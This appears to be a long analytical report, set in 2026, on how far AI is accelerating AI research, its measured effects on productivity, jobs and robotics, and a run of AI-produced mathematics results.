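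Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

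Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

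At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could meet the threshold on a forecast. That forecast comes from people with very good information and a lot of money at stake, but METR's estimate is better evidence that the pace had already changed.

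### How much faster the researchers are

To double the pace of progress, AI must more than double the speed of researchers, because they are only one input to progress. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, sets out the steps.

A model's ability depends on its software and on the computing power used to train it. Suppose that each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, because some of the acceleration may have other causes. Improving software takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they have to speed up by the square of the software gain, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace requires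 a larger and larger speed-up. For now, Cotra guesses that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast.

A tenfold speedup means, roughly, that a researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and coding in one day. This is much more demanding than having ten times as many staff, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's employees informally report a factor of about twelve.

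Kwa reached a lower figure in July by starting from the amount of code written. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, the simplest model gives an overall gain of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The gain is similar whether code and other work are good or poor substitutes for each other. If they are poor substitutes, eight times the code means that each hour of coding is vastly more productive, but researchers spend less time on it because other work limits their progress. If they are good substitutes, coding is only a few times faster and takes up nearly all of their time.

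Eight times as much code may not be worth eight times as much. AI may use more lines to do the same job, or researchers may make things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. When Kwa allowed for wordier code and smaller gains on the most important code, the result was close to two. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Kwa uses a conversion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which making researchers 2.8 times as fast would make overall research progress about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling overall progress would require researchers to be 3.5 times as fast by this method, and about ten times as fast by another. This wide gap shows how uncertain the link is between individual researchers' speed and a company's rate of progress.

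The figures don't settle the dispute about computing power either. Making researchers ten times as productive multiplies research input by 3.2 if there is no ceiling, and by 2.4 if the elasticity is 0.7. Both are close to what METR's estimate seems to require. The difference becomes large only at much higher productivity. If researchers are a thousand times as productive, research input is multiplied by 32 with no ceiling and by 4.5 with an elasticity of 0.7. A laboratory could therefore double its speed without seeing any sign of a bottleneck and still reach one soon afterwards.

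Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for these calculations. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold productivity gain in March 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questions that figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and asks for outside interviews and a more exact definition of what the company is measuring.

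Controlled experiments are also getting harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed kept some tasks out of its study because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thought its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured

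OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

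OpenAI was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday in its research organisation, a figure that was easy to misread. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that it measures how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the figure as one that makes a discovery in that time.

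In November, a second OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), stated that in October, agents working without help completed about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. The researchers who used agents most were spending up to $23,000 a day on them.

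Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but an intern that fails at more than half of its half-day assignments needs a lot of supervision. The word "including" in OpenAI's definition matters a great deal, because the system can do some tasks that take days but can't do them reliably.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress by October, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

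The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Something may have changed in the meantime, since Google released models very quickly that autumn, or AI may have been helping a good deal in ways that had not yet affected the index. The October finding should count for more until Google publishes new figures, because it rests on measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remark came without any.

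Google's October result is also the best real example of the bottleneck argument. A company can automate most of its code-writing and still improve its models at the old rate if something other than code-writing was limiting progress. Anthropic's experience may differ because its models are better at research, because it uses them differently, or because METR's estimate is too high.

### Time horizons and their limits

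METR also tracks how models improve on a fixed kind of test. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

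The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The 20 November 2026 update to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work in nine or ten months.

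A computer or a grader can check the answers to all of these tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. AI research also includes plenty of work that can't be checked this way, such as choosing which question to study. METR tested models on some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on work that is hard to score, so the gap may be temporary.

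AI agents do worse on companies' everyday work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks that take a person two to four hours, while METR's tests found that the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used a stricter measure, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates derived from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person up to about twelve minutes.

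Naam had to convert scores on a general index into time horizons, so the ratios may be off. Some of the tasks that researchers hand to agents may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. And Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, the company with the best evidence of acceleration. But a thirtyfold gap is too large to come only from problems like these. Time horizons are good evidence that AI is improving quickly at work with clear goals, but they are a poor guide to how long a researcher can safely let it work unsupervised on an ordinary project.

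METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress has the same limitation, since it also comes from well-specified tasks. Anthropic might be getting twice as fast at improving what benchmarks can measure, but not at everything. Models are also approaching the maximum score on its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

### A loop or an ordinary tool

Technology has long helped to improve itself. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example, but this hasn't caused an intelligence explosion because people still do the hard parts. Each generation of tools sped up their work, but further progress depended on people having new ideas. AI could be another tool of this kind. In that case, the company's research would speed up, perhaps to twice its old pace, and then stay at that pace.

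In a real feedback loop, the speed-up itself keeps growing as the models get better. There are signs of this at Anthropic, where code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In April the company described its AI-driven acceleration as well short of a doubling, and by November METR thought that the pace of progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose over roughly the same period. These measures differ and have wide error ranges, so they can't be combined into a single trend, but they all increased. Cotra's argument about easy ideas also supports this view, because sustaining a doubled pace should take more and more help from AI.

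People are still essential to AI research. METR reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. As long as that is true, a shortage of human judgment could limit progress much as a shortage of chips could.

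The early part of the loop has probably begun in at least one company, with people still doing the steps that need the most judgment. This goes beyond ordinary tool use because better models now noticeably shorten the time to the next ones. Nobody has shown that λ is larger than β, or that the process would keep speeding up without human involvement. Cotra writes that simple extrapolation, with each acceleration feeding the next, gives superintelligence within a year. That possibility should be taken seriously, partly because informed forecasters have been too cautious. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the extrapolation assumes that neither computing power nor judgment will limit progress, and Google's steady progress is a reason to doubt that.

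The world of late 2026 does not fit Forethought's *silent* intelligence explosion, which assumes that AI has modest effects and gives little warning until the explosion begins. Anthropic has told investors about its threshold, news agencies have reported METR's findings, and the heads of several AI companies have called for a slower pace. More than a billion people use AI, and it was changing mathematics and computer security before it could run a research project alone.

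The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is fairly hard to see from outside. Companies use their best models internally before anyone outside can test them, and at Anthropic those models provide the clear evidence of acceleration. METR saw the company's private figures and found that its public report in August had understated the acceleration. If the loop speeds up, outsiders may learn of it some months late, and at double the pace, each of those months would contain twice as much progress as before.

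## AI that does ordinary work across the economy

AI research employs few people. Ordinary work, from bookkeeping to nursing, earns most of the world's wages, so AI that could do much of it would directly change far more lives. In a 2025 Epoch AI article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's work. If so, the public will live through years of disruption before growth or technology takes off, much as in Forethought's turbocharged economy.

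### The argument for ordinary work first

Erdil and Barnett start with the sources of economic growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year in the United States between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the extra output an economy gets from the same workers and equipment.

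Only about half of those 0.8 points came from research and development. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) credits research paid for by private firms with 0.2 points. Public research is much smaller in scale but has wider benefits, and on one academic estimate it adds about 0.2 more. Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods contributed much of the rest of total factor productivity.

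On these figures, AI that could do any job would add most to the economy by doing ordinary ones. One per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. Doubling labour would raise output by about 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52), compared with about 9% for doubling research (2^0.12 = 1.09). Erdil and Barnett also test an assumption much more favourable to research: that it causes all growth in total factor productivity. Doubling research would then raise output by about 23%, still less than half the effect of doubling labour.

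While AI workers are scarce, however, the same figures imply that they would do more for the economy in research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so doubling all labour would take about 20 times as many AI workers as doubling the number of researchers, for only about six times the gain. But companies may still use their AI elsewhere because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it.

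The other half of the argument is that research takes more than abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics. Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US government survey of occupations and guessed that six need only abstract reasoning, including writing grant applications and standardising drug doses. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. Medical scientists also handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and operate electron microscopes. Erdil and Barnett then had the model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as needing physical presence or skilled use of computer programs. They concluded that AI able to do all of this could also do most other jobs.

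The labels are open to dispute. Erdil and Barnett counted teaching students as abstract reasoning, but not planning a study. Some of the tasks they excluded involve long projects or unfamiliar software, and AI has since become much better at both. Today's models can probably do more than six of the 14 tasks, though they would still need a robot to prepare a tissue sample.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI's early effects to be "diffuse" and "salient", meaning spread across the economy and obvious to most people. They think several waves of automation would change labour markets and public opinion before AI brought explosive growth or large advances in medicine. They also doubt that AI can greatly speed up its own development without much more computing power.

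### The case for AI research first

Medical science may be a poor guide to AI research, which has no tissue samples and takes place almost entirely on computers. Critics of the argument give other reasons to expect early automation of AI research. AI researchers earn so much that replacing them could pay even if AI workers were expensive. A bad idea usually leads only to a failed experiment, so an AI that is sometimes brilliant and often wrong can still be useful, which it could not be in surgery. No regulator requires a human to do the job. AI companies also know this job better than any other and have detailed records of how their staff do it.

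Critics also object that economic value doesn't measure strategic importance. Suppose one country automates its shops and offices while another automates chip design, weapons research and hacking. The first might become richer, but the second might be able to dictate terms to it. Rival governments could therefore speed up the second kind of automation even if it adds less to output. Erdil and Barnett could be right about where AI will earn the most money, but a different kind of AI could still be the first to change who holds power.

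They had argued that automating parts of research brought only marginal gains in speed. By late 2026, the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic had weakened this supporting point. Their central claim, though, is about *full* automation of research. To see whether ordinary work is ahead, we need to know how much AI has changed it so far.

### Wide use and fast-growing revenue

Many firms use AI, but most use it lightly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In their sample, 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

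Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use in the United States is growing rapidly, but that most firms use it either not very intensively or not at all.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than these surveys would suggest. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, prefers revenue to any benchmark because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd wondered whether Anthropic, which was responsible for most of the acceleration, could keep growing about tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI.

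Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier but only 47% more than in the previous quarter. At that pace, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, which is still extraordinary for a company of this size.

AI revenue is still small compared with the whole economy. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, roughly 0.2% of US output. Customers may get much more value from AI than they pay for it, but that value would have to be many times the price to stand out in national statistics.

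### Productivity

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy, because quarterly figures vary a lot and the first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%. Over the full year, productivity rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

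Much of the improvement also began too early for AI to have caused it. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup mostly reflects events before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June, so they could not include the strong third quarter.

AI's effect is easier to find in narrower data. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) covers an industry that includes software and publishing. Since generative AI appeared, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect to see an effect there first, though the timing alone can't prove that AI is responsible.

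Goldman Sachs analysts found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). These findings are compatible. If AI makes people 30% more productive in tasks that take up 5% of working hours, the economy saves only a little over 1% of its hours. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

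Executives who notice a productivity gain from AI may perceive a larger one than appears in their companies' accounts. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior executives in the United States, conducted around the end of 2025. On average, they thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% that year. The changes in revenue and staffing that they attributed to AI implied a smaller gain of about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

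Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is probably due to delay, since better work may take time to bring in more sales. The executives may also have overestimated how much AI helped, like the software developers who told METR that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, which makes the problem harder. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, by Highfill and Samuels, therefore estimates AI's effect indirectly. In its main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but the result becomes less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

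### Jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's data to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take on their tasks.

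They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

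The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay changed little. Employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does tasks in place of workers, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps them. A new graduate's knowledge comes largely from textbooks, which AI is also trained on, while an experienced employee often knows things that nobody has written down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

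Unemployment among new graduates had not risen sharply by summer 2026, which suggests that AI was not shutting many young people out of work altogether. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate to study graduates aged 22 to 25. They compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, because unemployment in this group always rises when students leave college. They found no significant increase, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

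This result is more consistent with the payroll study than it seems. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a shop manager is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. The growth in young people's employment in less exposed jobs would fit that explanation. If so, some young people may be earning or learning less than they would have without AI, even while the unemployment rate stays the same.

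European evidence also points to hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combined an official survey of technology in Danish firms with monthly records of wage payments. It estimated each firm's employment trend before 2023, then measured how far employment later departed from that trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen about 11% further below trend than at similar firms that did not use it. In occupations exposed to AI, employment at these firms was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

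All of the shortfall in total employment came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to noticeably change the national figures. These firms may also differ from others in ways that the method misses. For example, an owner who plans to stay small might choose both to buy AI and to hire less. About half of the adopters said in the survey that AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it a little less likely that AI alone explains an 11% gap.

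Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, says AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. The Stanford brief seems closer to the truth, because similar patterns in three countries make it fairly likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations. Nobody knows by how much, though, and none of this amounts to a transformation of work.

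Asking workers directly gives an even lower figure. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. But people rarely know why an employer didn't hire them, and they can't know about a job that was never advertised. If AI affects employment mainly through hiring, a survey like this would miss most of the effect.

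### Forecasts

Executives expect the effects to grow, though not dramatically. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, but employees at such firms expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected a productivity gain of 3% in 2026 alone, while their answers implied that AI would reduce total employment by less than 0.4% that year. They expected large companies to cut jobs and small ones to add a few. In Denmark, by contrast, smaller adopters fell behind, while large ones continued on their earlier trend.

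Finance chiefs are good at predicting their own firms' sales a year ahead, so these forecasts deserve some weight. But the forecasts are mostly about adding today's AI to today's businesses. Erdil and Barnett consider AI that can do nearly any job, which they think could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does now.

Company heads disagree about how AI will affect jobs, even over the next few years. Fairlie and Wu quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected more displacement by now than there has been. All three sell AI or the chips it runs on, so a commercial motive alone doesn't explain their different views.

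### From single tasks to whole jobs

A job usually contains some tasks that AI does badly, and one of these can be enough to keep a person employed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a researcher's attempt in February 2026 to hand over three pieces of his own work to AI. By then, AI had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks.

The AI systems could not do any of the three tasks well enough for him to use the result. One built a web page for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Another wrote an article from data he supplied, and after about forty comments he still preferred to start again. The third task, which takes a person about two hours, was to copy a finished article and its footnotes from one website to another. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

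He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each of the three tasks by the end of 2026, and about even odds of managing all of them by early 2029. Much better models have come out since, so these forecasts may already be too cautious. He did not expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do all three, because he would spend his time on other tasks. For example, if AI prepared better questions for the organisation's podcast, the difficult part would become asking a good follow-up during the conversation.

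This is one reason high scores on tests have not yet led to mass unemployment. It also means the effect on jobs could be sudden. A worker whose AI does 80% of the job may be well paid and five times as productive, then lose the job when AI can do the other 20%.

### Robots and physical work

The Epoch AI researcher was surprised that copying an article was so difficult for a system that could write one. Roboticists have known this pattern for decades as *Moravec's paradox*, in which tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup is easy for us because our ancestors evolved these abilities over a very long time, but both are still hard for machines.

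Robots have improved, however. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a setting where the same few movements recur all day. General-purpose language models can also control robots now. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

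A 96% success rate is impressive for a demonstration but poor for a factory. If a job has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it completes the job only about 66% of the time (0.96^10). To complete the job 95% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. An AI that writes code can run a test, find the mistake and try again with almost nothing lost, but a robot that drops a gearbox breaks it and can't simply try again.

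Robots are also likely to lag behind office AI because they have less to learn from. People have written a huge amount about law, programming and accounting, but there is no comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Robots also take longer to deploy in large numbers, because each one has to be built, installed and maintained, while a model that can do an office job can be copied as many times as there are chips to run it.

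Robots have had no visible effect on the productivity figures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American manufacturing fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

AI could therefore transform ordinary work twice, first in offices and some years later everywhere else. In between, plumbers and nurses might earn more, since people in a richer economy would want more of their work and AI couldn't do it. Or their wages might fall as former office workers retrained to compete with them. Either way, growth would be limited by how much people could build, move and repair by hand. The explosive growth that Erdil and Barnett describe probably won't happen until there are good robots, although AI already useful in research could help design them.

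### Job loss, wealth and public anger

Erdil and Barnett think it is a mistake to plan for advanced AI as if public opinion won't change. If millions of people lose their jobs to AI before AGI arrives, elections will be about AI by then. Governments could have years of experience with AI and strong public support for taxing it, restricting it, or paying people who can't find work.

So far, AI seems to reduce jobs in a way that provokes little political reaction. When ten thousand firms each hire one fewer graduate, nobody can identify the people affected, and the graduates themselves may put it down to bad luck. By contrast, a factory closure puts a thousand people in one town out of work on the same day, and they know whom to blame. If AI's effect on jobs stays this hard to see, a lot of damage could build up before there is much political response.

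But voters can react to what they fear as well as to what has happened to them. SmarterArticles describes a wide gap between how many workers have lost jobs to AI and what almost everyone believes about it. People may also feel other effects of AI first, such as higher prices, which affect everyone, including people whose jobs are safe. Building data centres has raised the price of memory chips and other equipment, and Carollo and colleagues report that AI has raised prices enough to increase overall US inflation.

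People could also get angry about who gets rich. American workers received 52.7% of business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, profit per unit of output at US companies outside finance rose by 18.7%. AI hasn't caused most of this so far, since labour's share was falling long before ChatGPT. But AI that replaces workers would lower the share further by moving income from employees to the owners of AI and other capital.

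That would change who holds power even if nobody went hungry. Governments that depend on taxing wages would have less money just as more people needed help. Strikes would lose their force in any job that AI could do, because employers would no longer need the strikers. The owners of AI companies would have more to spend on lobbying and election campaigns. Whether the public or the owners won would depend partly on how quickly people lost their jobs. If it took ten years, people would have time to organise while most of them still had some bargaining power, but they might not if it took two.

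A backlash could change which type of transformative AI comes first. Politicians under pressure to save jobs might require a human doctor, driver or accountant, which would slow the automation of ordinary work. These rules would do little to slow AI research, which directly threatens few voters' jobs and doesn't depend on customers. The world could then look calmer than it would have without the rules, while AI research continued almost as fast. Limits on data centres would slow both ordinary automation and AI research, because both need the computing power.

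## AI that does mathematics and science

Erdil and Barnett attributed only about a fifth of American productivity growth to research. But that share comes from an economy where trained researchers are scarce, so it is a poor guide to one where anyone with enough chips could add a million AI researchers.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He called it PASTA (*process for automating scientific and technological advancement*). It might be a single system or a collection of specialised ones.

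Karnofsky thought PASTA's inventions would be enough to transform the world even if it could do little else, such as nursing patients or selling houses. New ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. PASTA's owners could copy it as often as their hardware allowed, and the copies could look for cheaper ways to make more copies. This would extend the feedback loop of automated AI research to all of science. Science at that pace might soon produce brain emulations, or weapons able to wipe out humanity. Karnofsky used the idea partly to avoid the argument about AGI, which he thought his case did not need.

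PASTA is still a demanding standard, since no part of research can still require a human. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky later called this the weakest part of his argument, because AI might automate only 99% of the work. If a share *p* of a project takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 99% of the work allows a hundredfold speed-up, 90% allows a tenfold one, and half allows only a doubling.

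Mathematics needs no microscopes, patients or permits, so *p* can get closer to 1 there than in almost any other science. If scientific brilliance alone could change who holds power, mathematics would be a good place to look for that effect.

### The results of 2026

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that none of AI's new results was a major breakthrough on its own. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

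In the summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said the computing cost was under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 370 results, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The results include a proof of the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Programmers settle for approximate answers, and a method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 88% of the best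 possible score. The conjecture implies that for this and many other problems, doing even slightly better than the standard method is as hard as finding the exact answer. Now that it is proved, programmers can stop looking for a better all-purpose method, unless they expect to find a fast way to solve the problems exactly.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the *Riemann hypothesis* made with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which get rarer as numbers get larger. A simple rule gives each number *x* a chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Up to a trillion, the rule predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is wrong by only about 38,000. Alpöge's proof establishes that the error never grows much beyond the square root of the range, however far one counts. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence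 Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

Claude's answer to the *invariant subspace problem* came out on 2 December. When a globe turns, its axis stays where it was. Similarly, in any space with finitely many dimensions, a transformation that stretches, turns or skews the space keeps at least one line in place, if complex numbers are allowed. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in the infinite-dimensional spaces of quantum mechanics. Claude's five-page argument shows that it does not, by building a transformation that keeps nothing in place except the zero point and the entire space. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that two respected specialists announced the opposite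 answer in 2013 and withdrew it when a gap appeared.

### What anyone can do with them

These results have not made anybody noticeably more powerful, apart from bringing prestige to two companies. The Unique Games proof rules out better methods, and the invariant subspace paper rules out a result that mathematicians had hoped for. Number theorists had long worked on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by the time Alpöge's proof arrived, AI had also proved a weaker version with most of the same implications for number theory.

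Even some of the faster algorithms are faster only in theory. OpenAI found a way to multiply two very long numbers in fewer steps than a limit that had stood since the 1960s. The old method takes about *n* log *n* steps for numbers *n* digits long, and the new one replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. If these formulas are taken at face value, the new method saves less than one step in a trillion for numbers a billion billion digits long.

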